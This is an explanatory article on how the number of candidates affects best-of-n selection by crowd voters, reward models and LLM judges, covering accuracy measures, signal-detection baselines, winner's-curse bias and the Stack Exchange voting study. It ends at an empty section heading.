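# Choosing the best of many answers: how the number of candidates affects crowds, human raters and AI judges

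## What it means for selection to become less reliable

Choosing the best of several candidates is common on the internet and in artificial intelligence. On a question-and-answer site, readers vote on posted answers. In an AI system, a program may sample several outputs from a language model for one request, and a person, a second model or an automatic test then selects one. There may be two candidates or several hundred. As the number of candidates, n, increases, the best one tends to be better, but the selector has to find it among more alternatives, which could make the choice worse.

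Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer communities on subjects from programming to cooking, is the classic crowd case. The person who asks a question may accept one answer as helpful, and other users with enough reputation may vote any answer up or down. By default, the site ranks answers by up-votes minus down-votes. In *The myopia of crowds*, Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues (2017) suggested from the voting records that crowd judgements "may become less reliable" as answers accumulate, meaning that votes become a poorer guide to quality. "Reliable" has other meanings too, and whether selection becomes less reliable depends a good deal on which meaning is used.

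### Best-of-n and its selectors

In AI, this procedure is called best-of-n. A language model independently generates n responses to a prompt x, a scoring function r gives each response y a score r(x, y), and the system returns the response with the highest score. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) uses this definition, with a reward model (a model trained to predict human preference or correctness) as the scoring function. The method does not change the model that wrote the responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the reward model as a reranker.

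The selector is whoever or whatever makes the choice, and the simplest selector is a person. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can offer several solutions to one task and let the user pick, according to a company announcement quoted in the forum thread *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*. In *Codex Pro suggestion to the product team*, a user describes having another model choose instead. The user requests four versions, pastes them and the original request into a chat with that model, and asks which version fits the request best.

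That second model is a judge model, a language model instructed to score, compare or rank outputs. *JudgeStealer* (2026) distinguishes it from a reward model. A judge model takes its criteria from the prompt, so the same model can judge both essays and code, but its verdicts may change with the wording of the prompt, the order of the responses and the randomness of text generation. A reward model's criteria are fixed by its training data, and it usually gives no explanation. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard way to train a reward model. The model learns from pairs of outputs, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. It assigns them scores r₁ and r₂ such that the probability of the first beating the second is exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)). Outputs with equal scores are equally likely to win, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring output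 about a 73% chance.

A verifier is cruder but often more reliable. It either accepts or rejects each candidate, as a unit test does with a program or a proof checker does with a proof. It may accept several candidates or none, so another rule is then needed to make the final choice. AlphaCode, an early program-writing system described in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), sampled a large number of programs, filtered them by how they behaved when run, and clustered the remaining ones to get a small set to submit.

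### Three ways of presenting the candidates

A selector can receive the candidates all together, in pairs, or one at a time. Researchers who study judge models call these listwise, pairwise and pointwise judging. The differences matter more as the number of candidates grows.

Showing all the candidates at once takes a single judgement and allows direct comparison, but the selector has to cope with the length and order of the list. Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, gave language models lists of 5 to 160 options at once, and up to 640 in an extension. Showing candidates in pairs keeps each comparison small but requires more of them. Judging every pair takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 6 for four candidates and 120 for sixteen. A knockout tournament needs only n − 1, but one bad verdict can eliminate the best candidate. Scoring candidates one at a time takes n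 judgements and no comparisons. A long list cannot impair a model that scores each candidate in a fresh session, because the model never sees the list, but it can give several candidates the same score.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows how large that weakness can be. One judge model, GPT-5, assessed the same 7,000 pairs of responses in two ways. When it scored each response separately from 0 to 100, the two scores were equal in 59.8% of pairs. When the prompt asked directly which response was better, it called a tie in 3.9%. The direct comparisons captured 61% of the possible improvement over a random pick, compared with 21% for the separate scores. Both figures are inflated by 500 easy pairs in which one response was deliberately unhelpful. The advantage of direct comparison also does not always carry over to larger sets. In a stricter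 test that had four candidates and took account of the computation used, comparing all pairs did worse than scoring each response separately. An effect of n found under one format may therefore not appear under another, even with the same judge.

### Four measures that can disagree

Statisticians have studied this problem for decades as "ranking and selection", mostly to choose among options such as simulated factory designs or medical treatments. *Economics of Selection in Ranking & Selection* (Chick, Li and Hong, 2026) lists the field's usual measures. The probability of correct selection is the chance of picking the true best candidate. The probability of good selection is the chance of picking a candidate within a preset margin of the best. The expected opportunity cost is the average gap in value between the best candidate and the one picked.

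The first of these is what AI researchers call top-1 accuracy. It treats every miss alike, so second-best counts the same as dreadful. The opportunity cost is the other side of a second measure, the expected quality of the pick: how good the chosen candidate is on average. A third measure, recovery, puts that quality on a scale running from random choice to perfect choice:

recovery = (quality of the pick − quality of a random pick) / (quality of the best − quality of a random pick)

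Zero means the selector did no better than choosing at random, 100% means it picked the best candidate every time, and a negative figure means it did worse than random. The fourth measure is agreement, either between different raters or between repeated judgements by the same rater.

Take four candidates worth 9, 8, 5 and 3 points. A random pick is worth 6.25 on average.

| Selector | Top-1 accuracy | Mean quality | Recovery | Agreement between two runs |
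|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the 9 half the time, the 3 half the time | 50% | 6 | −9% | 50% |
| Always picks the 8 | 0% | 8 | 64% | 100% |
| Always picks the 3 | 0% | 3 | −118% | 100% |
| Picks at random | 25% | 6.25 | 0% | 25% |

The selector in the top row finds the best candidate twice as often as chance would, but its picks are worse on average than random ones. Most people would prefer the selector that always takes the 8, even though it never finds the best candidate. Neither top-1 accuracy nor agreement distinguishes it from the selector that always takes the 3.

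The measures can move in opposite directions as n grows. In the same example, suppose the model first produces only the 5 and the 3, and the selector always takes the 5. Top-1 accuracy and recovery are both 100%, and quality is 5. If the 9 and the 8 are then added and the selector always takes the 8, accuracy falls to zero and recovery to 64%, but quality rises to 8, so the user gets a much better answer.

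This conflict disappears when each candidate is either right or wrong, as with the final answer to a sum. Quality is then 1 or 0, and the mean quality of the pick is the share of picks that are correct. Top-1 accuracy equals that share too, provided it gives credit for any correct candidate when there are several. Malik and colleagues devoted part of their benchmark to requests with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score all seven colours above every wrong answer, without scoring red much higher than green.

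Recovery can also mislead because it depends on the starting point. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (Kim, 2026), a model converted pictures of tables into web-page code and revised each result seven times, and a judge model chose among the eight versions. Kim measured recovery from the first version instead of from a random one. On a set of 476 financial tables, where the revisions mostly did harm, the judge's recovery was −33%. Measured from a random pick, the same choices recover about 25%. Most of that 25% came from a rule that gave ties to the earliest version. With ties broken at random, recovery falls to under 2%.

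### What agreement can and cannot show

Agreement is the easiest of the four to measure because it doesn't require knowing which candidate is best. For the same reason, high agreement doesn't show that the choice is good. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) had two small open models score 300 responses three times each. One gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the responses, and the other for 92.3%. Their correlations with the average score of nine human raters were only 0.28 and 0.34, although the humans agreed with one another almost perfectly. These are old, weak judges, and stronger ones would match the human scores better. But judges of any strength can agree for reasons unrelated to quality, as ten raters would if they all picked the first item on a list.

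Low agreement is more informative, up to a point. Kim ran the judge's scoring three times on 39 tables, with the randomness of the model's output set to its minimum, and the same version or versions came top in every run for only 16 of them. If one candidate is clearly best, a selector that makes different choices on identical inputs must be wrong some of the time. But if the two leading candidates are nearly equal, switching between them has almost no effect on the quality of the selection. An average can hide which of these is happening. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judge models reversed their verdicts on identical pairs about 14% of the time on average, but the rate for the median question was only 4% to 6%. The mean was higher because the verdict was close to a coin toss on a minority of questions.

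A judge can be consistent with itself and still disagree with other judges, and *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, treats these two properties separately.

People often use a fifth number in place of all of these, the correlation between a judge's scores and a trusted set of scores across many prompts. Landesberg shows why this is misleading. In 5,000 prompts with four candidates each, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but only 0.27 within a single prompt. Most of the variation in quality (81%) was between prompts, since some requests get poor answers from every model. A judge can get a good overall correlation by detecting these differences, but that doesn't help it choose in best-of-n, where all the candidates answer the same prompt. GPT-5's top-1 accuracy was 31.6%, and its recovery was 21.0%.

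### Chance moves with n

Whether 31.6% is good depends on how often a random guess would be right. If one of n candidates is the best, a random pick finds it with probability 1/n, which is 50% for two candidates and 25% for four. In the lists that Lin and colleagues used, this probability runs from 20% with 5 options to under 0.2% with 640. Raw accuracies at different n are therefore not comparable, and a drop in accuracy as n grows is little evidence by itself that selection has become less reliable. Agreement rates have the same problem, because two people choosing at random also agree with probability 1/n.

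One correction is to rescale accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfect selection scores 1, using the formula (accuracy − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n), where n is the number of candidates. The research group Epoch AI makes this kind of adjustment to multiple-choice benchmarks before combining them into an index. Another correction is to divide accuracy by chance. The two can disagree. If a selector is right 60% of the time with two candidates and 40% of the time with four, its raw accuracy falls by 20 percentage points, its rescaled score stays at 20%, and its accuracy as a multiple of chance rises from 1.2 to 1.6. None of these figures shows whether the selector has become worse at telling candidates apart. That requires a fixed-skill baseline, which is the accuracy expected at each n from a selector whose ability to separate two candidates stays the same.

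The effect of adding candidates also depends on what they are. Lin and colleagues kept exactly one correct option in every list, so a longer list only added wrong options and could not improve the pick. When candidates are sampled from a model, each new one may be better than all the earlier ones, so a selector can miss the best candidate more often and still pick a better one than it would have from a smaller set. Results from tests with one correct option therefore cannot establish that drawing more samples makes the final answer worse.

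### Producing an answer and reporting a score

Best-of-n can be used to produce an answer or to report how good a model is. A selector producing an answer has to choose without an answer key, whereas an evaluator has the key and may count a task as solved if any of several outputs is right. The resulting score is usually called pass@k. If a model gets exactly one of four samples right on every task, its reported score is 100%, but a user who picks a sample at random gets a correct answer a quarter of the time. *Inference Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) also uses repeated samples to evaluate models, since a correct answer among them shows that a model has room to gain from stronger verification.

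Published results mix these conventions. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records one set of tests that used pass@12 for hacking exercises, often pass@1 for self-improvement tasks, and "consensus@32", the most common of 32 answers, for multiple-choice questions on biological risk. These figures differ in how closely they match what a user could obtain. Anyone could take a majority vote, because it needs no answer key. Pass@12 requires a way to recognise success. A hacker generally knows when a break-in has worked, so the pass@12 figure may be nearly attainable in practice for hacking exercises, though it would not be for an essay or a medical opinion.

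*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction in its tests of leading models, which could submit answers to a task repeatedly. In one condition, the model learned after each submission whether its answer was correct, and the run ended at the first full success. In the other, it was told only that its answer had been received, and had to judge for itself whether it had solved the task. Feedback on correctness helped most on an expert-knowledge exam and a set of software-repair tasks, where it could guide further attempts. The paper recommends that evaluators state design choices like this one and compare models at equal computing budgets.

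## Why accuracy falls even when the evaluator's skill does not

A fixed-skill baseline needs a theory of how selectors make mistakes. Psychologists have had one since 1927, when Louis Thurstone proposed that a person's impression of an object varies from one occasion to the next around a stable average, following a normal distribution. Someone comparing two objects compares these impressions, and makes a mistake when the weaker object gives the stronger impression. In a 1966 textbook, David Green and John Swets set out signal detection theory, a general account of perception along these lines. A listener in a typical experiment picks which of several intervals contained a faint tone, but the mathematics applies to any selector that scores candidates with some error and takes the highest. *Selecting the top-quality item through crowd scoring* (2015), for instance, models online workers this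 way.

### One good candidate among equals

Suppose one candidate is better than the rest, and the rest are equally good. Impressions are scaled so that an ordinary candidate's average is zero and the standard deviation of a single impression is one. The best candidate's average impression is then d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which measures the selector's skill at this task. When d′ is 0, the selector cannot tell the best candidate from the others, and when d′ is 1, the best candidate's average lead is as large as the typical error.

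The selector is right when the best candidate gives the strongest impression of all. Let x be the strength of that impression. Its probability density is φ(x − d′), where φ is the standard normal curve. One ordinary candidate falls below x with probability Φ(x), the area under the curve to the left of x. If the errors are independent, all n − 1 ordinary candidates fall below x with probability Φ(x) multiplied by itself n − 1 times. Adding up over every possible x gives the top-1 accuracy:

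P(n) = ∫ φ(x − d′) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

With two candidates this reduces to Φ(d′/√2). For larger n it has no simple form, but *A revised table of d' for M-alternative forced choice* (Hacker and Ratcliff, 1979) gives computed values for 2 to 1,000 alternatives. *Probability of being correct with 1 of M orthogonal signals* (Green and Dai, 1991) gives an approximation accurate to within a quarter of a percentage point. At d′ = 1 the results are as follows.

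| n | Chance | Top-1 accuracy | Rescaled so that chance is 0 | Multiple of chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 76.0% | 52% | 1.5 |
| 4 | 25% | 55.2% | 40% | 2.2 |
| 8 | 12.5% | 38.5% | 30% | 3.1 |
| 16 | 6.3% | 26.1% | 21% | 4.2 |

The selector is equally skilled in every row. Accuracy falls by 50 percentage points because the best candidate has to beat its luckiest rival, and the more rivals there are, the stronger an impression the luckiest one makes on average. A single rival's impression averages 0. The strongest impression among three rivals averages 0.85, which is still below the best candidate's 1, but among seven it averages 1.35 and among fifteen 1.74.

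Both of the usual corrections for chance change with the number of candidates even when skill is constant. The rescaled score falls by more than half, which looks like a decline in skill, while the multiple of chance almost triples, which looks like an improvement. The selector that is right 60% of the time with two candidates and 40% of the time with four discriminates better in the larger set, despite its lower accuracy. Hacker and Ratcliff's tables give d′ = 0.36 for the first figure and 0.52 for the second, and constant skill would have produced only 35% accuracy with four candidates.

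Statisticians reached the same integral while planning experiments. In 1954, Bechhofer asked how many observations of each option are needed to rank the options correctly with a chosen probability. The answer depends on how the true values are arranged, so Bechhofer planned for the hardest arrangement, called the "least favorable configuration". If the aim is to find the single best option and its minimum lead is known, this is the arrangement in which every rival is tied for second place, exactly that far behind. Fabian (1962), in *On Multiple Decision Methods for Ranking Population Means*, concluded that planning for this case makes practical sense when choosing the largest of several means, though not for every ranking problem. The table above assumes that all rivals are tied, so it shows the lowest accuracy possible with a lead of d′ = 1. If some rivals are worse than the runner-up, accuracy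 is higher.

Answering Bechhofer's question also shows how many more ratings are needed to offset the fall in accuracy. Averaging independent ratings raises d′ in proportion to the square root of their number. Keeping accuracy at 76% with sixteen candidates requires a d′ of about 2.54, so each candidate needs about six and a half times as many ratings as it would with two candidates.

### Candidates sampled from one model

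In best-of-n the candidates are rarely one good answer and a row of equals. One model writes all of them, and their quality varies. Suppose that for a given prompt the quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The best of n candidates is then, on average, σ × eₙ above the mean, where eₙ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution:

eₙ = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

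*Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the general formula, which also covers the second best, the third best and lower ranks. *Tables of Expected Values of Order Statistics and Products of Order Statistics* (Teichroew, 1956) gives the values for samples of up to twenty, and *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists the maximum for samples of up to 200. The expected maximum rises by less with each doubling: it is 0.56 for two candidates, 1.03 for four, 1.42 for eight and 1.77 for sixteen. For a hundred candidates it is 2.51.

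As the number of candidates grows, the second best improves faster than the best, so the gap between them narrows. On average, the gap is 1.13σ with two candidates, 0.48σ with sixteen and 0.36σ with a hundred. Close pairs are harder to judge. When GPT-5 compared responses directly in Landesberg's experiment, it was right on 66.3% of the pairs with the smallest differences in quality and 94.1% of those with the largest. But choosing the worse of two candidates also loses less quality when they are close.

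To find the quality of the pick, let ρ be the correlation between the selector's score and true quality among candidates for the same prompt. If the two are jointly normal, a candidate whose score is z standard deviations above the average has an expected quality ρσz above the average. This is ordinary regression to the mean: with ρ = 0.5, a candidate that looks two standard deviations better than average is, on average, one standard deviation better. The selector picks the highest score, and the highest of n standardised scores averages eₙ. The expected gain over a random pick is therefore

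gain = ρ × σ × eₙ

*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proves this result and notes that animal and plant breeders have long used it. In their "breeder's equation", the improvement from one round of selection is the product of the strictness of the selection, its accuracy and the variation in the stock. A larger n makes the selection stricter but doesn't change the accuracy or the variation.

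The next table applies the formula to a mediocre selector with ρ = 0.5. Quality is in units of σ above the average candidate. The accuracies are exact for n = 2 and estimated for the rest.

| n | Quality of the best | Lead of best over second best | Quality of the pick | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.13 | 0.28 | 67% |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 46% |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 33% |
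| 16 | 1.77 | 0.48 | 0.88 | 24% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.36 | 1.25 | 11% |

The selector misses the best candidate a third of the time with two candidates and about nine times out of ten with a hundred, but its average pick improves from 0.28 to 1.25, roughly from the 61st to the 89th percentile of single outputs. A hundred candidates are therefore better for anyone who wants a good answer, if the extra outputs are cheap enough.

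The selector's recovery is 50% in every row, because the quality of its pick and the quality of the best candidate grow in the same proportion. In this model, recovery equals ρ. Yet the average shortfall from the best candidate rises from 0.28σ to 1.25σ. The gap between the best and second-best candidates shrinks as candidates are added, but the selector also picks from further down the order. An engineer who measures only the quality of the pick will therefore see steady improvement, even as the pick falls further short of the best.

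The prediction that recovery equals ρ holds up fairly well in Landesberg's data. Five judge models scored responses to the same sample of 500 prompts. Their within-prompt correlations with the reference scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.70, so the predicted recoveries ranged from 23% to 70%. The observed recoveries ranged from 18.6% to 69.4%, and each was within six percentage points of its prediction. In the main experiment, GPT-5's recovery was six points below the prediction. Landesberg attributes this mainly to ties, since the judge used only about 20 distinct scores. All of these tests had four candidates, however, so they support the link between ρ and recovery but don't show that ρ would stay the same with forty.

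As the number of candidates grows, any imperfect selector's chance of picking the very best one (its top-1 accuracy) approaches zero. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* estimates how strongly a selector's scores must correlate with true quality for it to pick the best candidate half the time. The required correlation is 0.58 with four candidates, 0.75 with eight, 0.83 with sixteen and 0.91 with a hundred. The page argues that failing to find the very best is therefore weak evidence against a selection method, because even a correlation of 0.9999 will fail in a large enough pool. That seems right for most uses of best-of-n, but it is less convincing where only the top candidate has any value, as in a contest with one prize.

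Extra candidates also make up for a weak selector only slowly. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* converts accuracy on random pairs into a correlation with the formula

pairwise accuracy = ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π

so that ρ = 0.5 corresponds to being right on two pairs out of three. A judge that is right on 61.5% of pairs has a correlation of 0.35, and one that is right on 79.4% has a correlation of 0.80. In the model, the weaker judge needs 907 candidates to match what the stronger one gets from eight.

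The two tables need different baselines, even for selectors that do equally well with two candidates. A selector that is right on two thirds of pairs would be right about 16% of the time when one of sixteen candidates is good and the other fifteen are equally weak, but 24% of the time when one model supplies all sixteen. In the second case, the best candidate improves as the set grows, so its lead over the average rival widens even though its lead over the runner-up shrinks. A researcher who applied the first baseline to sampled outputs would expect too low an accuracy and could miss a real decline in skill.

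### Why the winner's score is too high

A selector that picks the highest-scoring candidate tends to pick one that scoring errors favoured. The winner's score therefore overstates its quality, and the overstatement grows with the number of candidates.

Suppose that each score equals true quality plus independent noise. Let the noise have variance τ², so that the scores have standard deviation s = √(σ² + τ²). The winning score is on average s × eₙ above the mean. The correlation between score and quality is σ/s, so by the formula for the gain, the winner's true quality is on average (σ²/s) × eₙ above the mean. Subtracting the second from the first leaves

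overstatement = (τ²/s) × eₙ

or the noise variance divided by the standard deviation of the scores, times the expected maximum. With ρ = 0.5 and σ = 1, the scores have a standard deviation of 2 and the noise has a variance of 3. Among sixteen candidates, the winner appears to be 3.53 better than average and is really 0.88 better. Among a hundred it appears to be 5.02 better and is really 1.25 better. At every n, noise accounts for three quarters of the apparent lead. The share is 1 − ρ² in general, so someone who knows ρ can multiply the lead by ρ² to get an honest estimate. That correction doesn't change which candidate wins: Landesberg proves that no order-preserving adjustment of the scores can, except by the way it breaks ties.

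Some overstatement is unavoidable even when the errors are far from normally distributed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of how developers choose which model versions to publish on a public ranking, proves that the highest of two or more independent, noisy estimates of the same skill exceeds that skill on average.

The size of the effect depends on how the scores are collected. In *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026) compared eight ways of running one small language model, with and without worked examples. They then simulated choosing among the eight with a budget of 64 exam questions. When all eight faced the same 64 questions, the winner's reported accuracy exceeded the true accuracy of the best configuration by 3.1 percentage points on average. When each faced its own set of eight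 questions, the excess was 18.9 points. Part of the difference arises because a score based on 64 questions varies less than one based on eight. The rest arises because an easy set of shared questions raises all the configurations' scores together and gives none of them an advantage.

Despite the inflated scores, the chosen configuration's true score was only 0.4 points below the best one's with shared questions and 2.5 points below with separate ones. Inflation alone therefore does not show that selection has failed.

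Measuring the winner again with a separate test removes the upward bias in its score, provided the two tests' errors are unrelated. *The random analyst* (2026) shows that the size of the bias depends on the correlation between the score used for choosing and the error in the number the analyst finally reports. The bias is at its full size when the analyst reports the same score that was used for choosing. It is only partly removed when the two tests share some errors, as when one judge model picks the answer and a similar one grades it.

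### Where the assumptions fail

The shape of the error distribution matters more as n grows, because a larger set gives rare, large errors more chances to occur. The exponential formula used to train reward models extends to n candidates by adding a term to its denominator for each one, and it corresponds to errors with a longer upper tail than the normal distribution. If a selector is right 76% of the time with two candidates and its skill stays constant, its accuracy with sixteen would be 26% under normal errors and 17% under the longer-tailed ones. A fall to 20% would therefore suggest worse judgement if errors were assumed to be normal, but slightly better judgement if they were assumed to have the longer tail.

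Viakhirev and colleagues bound how much the shape of the error distribution can affect the winner's score. For a given total amount of independent noise, the largest error among four candidates can average at most 19% more than it would with identically distributed normal errors. Among fifty candidates, it can average more than twice as much. Formulas that assume normal errors are therefore reasonable for a handful of candidates but less reliable for dozens. Real scores can also have unusually large errors near the top of their range, and adding candidates may then make the pick worse.

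The gain from adding candidates also depends on how their quality is distributed. The formula for the gain is based on a normal distribution, which has no upper limit, so the predicted quality of the best candidate keeps rising as the set grows. But an answer to an arithmetic problem can't be better than correct, so once the set nearly always contains a correct answer, more candidates can improve the best one very little.

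Candidates can depend on one another, and so can the errors in their scores. If sixteen outputs are four answers, each in four wordings, the gain is close to that from four candidates. Errors that affect every candidate equally don't change which one is chosen. In the crowd-scoring model in *Selecting the top-quality item through crowd scoring*, each worker has a personal bias, and a generous worker who rates every candidate raises all the scores by the same amount. If different workers rate different candidates, however, that generosity adds noise to the comparison and can change which candidate wins. Dependent errors also do harm when a selector overrates some feature, such as length, because a larger set is more likely to contain a candidate with a lot of it.

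The formulas also assume that the noise is equally large for every candidate. If it isn't, the selector favours the candidates it judges least accurately. If eight of sixteen equally good candidates have twice the noise of the other eight, the winner comes from the noisier eight more than 80% of the time. R Documentation's *d' for m-alternative Forced-choice* specifies that the conversion from accuracy to d′ requires a chooser with no preference for any position in the list. Position bias violates this condition, so experimenters have to vary the best candidate's position before using the tables.

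A baseline computed from average accuracy can also be wrong when skill differs from task to task. Suppose a selector choosing between two candidates is always right on half the tasks and right 52% of the time on the other half, barely better than chance. Its average is 76%, the same as that of the selector with d′ = 1. With sixteen candidates and unchanged skill, it would still be right on all the easy tasks but on only about 7% of the hard ones, for an average just over 50%. The baseline computed from its two-candidate average would be 26%. If its skill fell and it averaged 40%, comparison with that baseline would wrongly suggest that its skill had improved. Researchers can avoid this error by computing the baseline separately for easy and hard tasks.

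### How to detect a real decline

Falling accuracy is evidence of worse judgement only when it falls more than it would at constant skill. Suppose a judge model picks the one correct answer 70% of the time from four candidates and 35% of the time from sixteen. Hacker and Ratcliff's tables give a d′ of 1.49 for the first result, and the same d′ predicts about 42% accuracy with sixteen candidates. The added candidates therefore account for about 28 points of the 35-point drop. The other seven or so reflect weaker discrimination, with d′ falling from 1.49 to 1.29.

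A seven-point difference is hard to detect with 200 tasks in each condition, because the margin of error on each accuracy is more than six points. Any error in the measured accuracy with four candidates also affects the prediction for sixteen. If the true accuracy with four is 68% or 72% instead of 70%, the expected accuracy with sixteen is 39% or 44%. Testing several values of n helps because it shows whether the shortfall keeps growing. When a study compares only four candidates with sixteen, it is easy to mistake sampling error for a real shortfall, or the reverse.

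The same question arose in vision research, where people asked to find a target among other shapes do worse as the number of shapes increases. Psychologists long took this as a sign that attention can handle only one item at a time. According to *Visual Clutter Causes High-Magnitude Errors*, many later studies instead explained the result with signal detection theory, in which every extra shape adds another noisy impression that might be mistaken for the target. The two explanations predict different amounts of decline. *Set-size effects for sampled shapes* reports that models in which only the noise accumulates predict slopes of 0.20 to 0.35, where the slope describes how quickly the difference needed to spot the target grows with the number of shapes. On the usual logarithmic scales, doubling the number of shapes then raises the required difference by 15% to 27%. Models with limited attention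 predict a slope of about 1, which means the required difference roughly doubles.

Earlier experiments on judging orientation had found slopes of 0.23 and 0.37, close to what noise alone would produce. When the shapes were turned to random angles, the slope was 1.1, far too steep for the noise models to explain. But a steep slope does not identify the cause. *A major role for retrieval and/or comparison in the set-size effects* points out that adding items to a display usually packs them closer together, and neighbouring shapes then interfere with one another even if the viewer's attention is unlimited.

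## The Stack Exchange finding and the experiment that followed it

Burghardt and colleagues looked at what sort of answer people chose on Stack Exchange, and whether that changed as the list of answers grew. They could not measure how often the crowd was right, because nobody knows for certain which answer is best and the votes are themselves the site's main evidence of quality. In a vision experiment, by contrast, the researcher knows which shape is the target and can compare people's accuracy with a baseline.

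### A separate model for each number of answers

The study covered 250 communities from August 2009 to September 2014. The published paper reports about 9.5 million questions and 34.7 million votes. A 2016 preprint by Burghardt and colleagues gave smaller totals, five million posts and 23 million votes. The analysis used only questions with at least two answers, one of which the asker had accepted. It treated technical communities, non-technical communities and "meta" boards (where users discuss a community's own policies) separately. It also distinguished three kinds of choice: votes before the asker accepted an answer, votes afterwards, and the acceptance itself.

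For each combination, the researchers fitted a separate model at every number of answers from 2 to 20. The model was a logistic regression, which estimates the probability that a user chooses a given answer as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)))

Each x is an attribute of the answer just before the choice, and each β is the weight of that attribute. The twelve attributes included the answer's place on the page, its score, its age, its length, its share of the words in the answers to that question, its readability and its writer's reputation. The researchers converted most of them to percentiles to make their weights comparable. The fitting method penalised large weights, so attributes with little predictive value dropped out. The researchers fitted the models to choices made before 2014 and tested them on choices made in 2014.

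The researchers modelled each answer as a separate yes-or-no decision. They didn't use the more obvious model, the exponential formula used to train reward models, extended to n candidates, because the voting data seemed to contradict it. That formula implies that a new answer doesn't change the odds of one existing answer being picked over another.

### What changed as answers accumulated

An answer's place on the page and its share of the words had the largest weights. Users favoured answers near the top and answers that took up much of the text, and askers did so more than voters. Readability, links and the writer's reputation mattered little. On most boards, both of the large weights rose with the number of answers, though the weight on word share hardly changed on meta boards. The weight on an answer's own word count was slightly negative, so users were not simply drawn to long answers.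 Burghardt and colleagues suggest that a relatively long answer attracts attention on a crowded page. That is plausible, but word count and word share are closely related, which can make their effects hard to separate in a regression.

The rise in the weight on page order depends on how one measures position. The researchers divided an answer's place by the number of answers, so third place out of three and tenth out of ten both count as 1. If b is the effect of moving down one place and n is the number of answers, the weight on this scale is n × b. A constant effect per place would therefore give a weight five times as large with ten answers as with two. The researchers acknowledge that the effect per place fell as answers accumulated, even though the difference between the top and the bottom of the page mattered more. They defend their scale by saying that they are studying the relative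 attention that answers receive. That is reasonable, but "people rely more on position" is true only in that sense.

Choices also became more predictable. The paper measures this with AUC, the probability that the model rates a randomly picked chosen answer above a randomly picked rejected one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. AUC rose with the number of answers and reached 0.9 or more. On technical boards, the full model predicted better than a model that used only page order when there were few answers, but with enough answers the two did almost equally well.

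The rise in predictability is, on its own, weak evidence that voters had stopped reading and were clicking on whatever came first. The site sorts answers by votes, so if earlier voters had any judgement, the better answers were already near the top, and discerning voters would choose from there too. Suppose a page is sorted perfectly by quality, and voters ignore position and form impressions that have a correlation of 0.5 with quality, however long the list is. With two answers, the one they choose stands above the rejected one 67% of the time. With ten, the chosen answer stands above a random rejected one about 74% of the time, and with twenty about 77%, because longer lists contain more answers that are clearly bad. Position becomes a better predictor even though the voters' judgement hasn't changed. Real pages are not perfectly sorted, and this effect may not account for all of the observed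 rise.

Acceptance allows a better comparison because the answer usually stays the same while its status changes. Voters tended to favour the answer even before the asker accepted it. They usually favoured it more afterwards, and the effect of acceptance grew with the number of answers. Burghardt and colleagues infer that voters treat acceptance as a sign of quality, especially when there is a lot to read.

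Accepting an answer not only gave it a tick but also moved it to the top of the page, whatever its score, as Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman note in *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*. The 2017 paper describes the default order as based on score alone. If its page-order variable ignored the move, the weight on acceptance includes some of the advantage of being first, which is likely to be larger in a long list. Stack Exchange has since stopped pinning accepted answers to the top on Stack Overflow, its largest site, so votes cast there after the change could help separate the effect of the tick from the effect of position.

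None of these results measures the quality of the chosen answers. The researchers had no expert marks or answer key, so they could not calculate top-1 accuracy, mean quality or recovery. They inferred the loss of reliability from users' increasing use of cues that seem unrelated to quality. The site's two signals of quality, an answer's score and its acceptance, could not settle the question because they were only weakly correlated (0.1 to 0.2, according to the preprint). The published paper calls its findings "consistent with, but not proof of," the idea that people with limited time use shortcuts, such as taking the first answer that seems good enough (satisficing). The researchers recommended a laboratory study that controlled for quality.

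### Better answers or different voters

Even the change in behaviour could have another explanation, which is that later answers improve on earlier ones. If people wait until they have something better to add, votes will shift towards newer answers as the list grows, and voters will be right to favour them. Burghardt and colleagues tested this by including the order in which answers arrived as a factor. Its weight was small and did not change significantly with the number of answers. If later answers kept improving, voters should have shown a strong and growing preference for recent ones. This counts against the idea as a general explanation, though it doesn't show that late answers are never better.

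The researchers could not rule out another possibility, which they call the "lazy voter" hypothesis. Questions usually gain answers as they age, so people who vote on long lists tend to arrive later, and they may rely on shortcuts however long the list is. The paper cites earlier research on Stack Overflow which found that people who answer a question early have higher reputations than those who answer late, and voters may differ in the same way. Questions with more answers also attract more views, so they may reach people beyond the regulars who see new questions. The age of an answer had little effect on votes, which is evidence against the hypothesis, but none of the twelve attributes describes the voter.

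Showing people fewer answers should help if long lists make them careless, but it would change little if careless people just happen to see the long lists. Voting records can't easily distinguish these two explanations, but an experiment that assigns list length at random can.

### Two answers or eight

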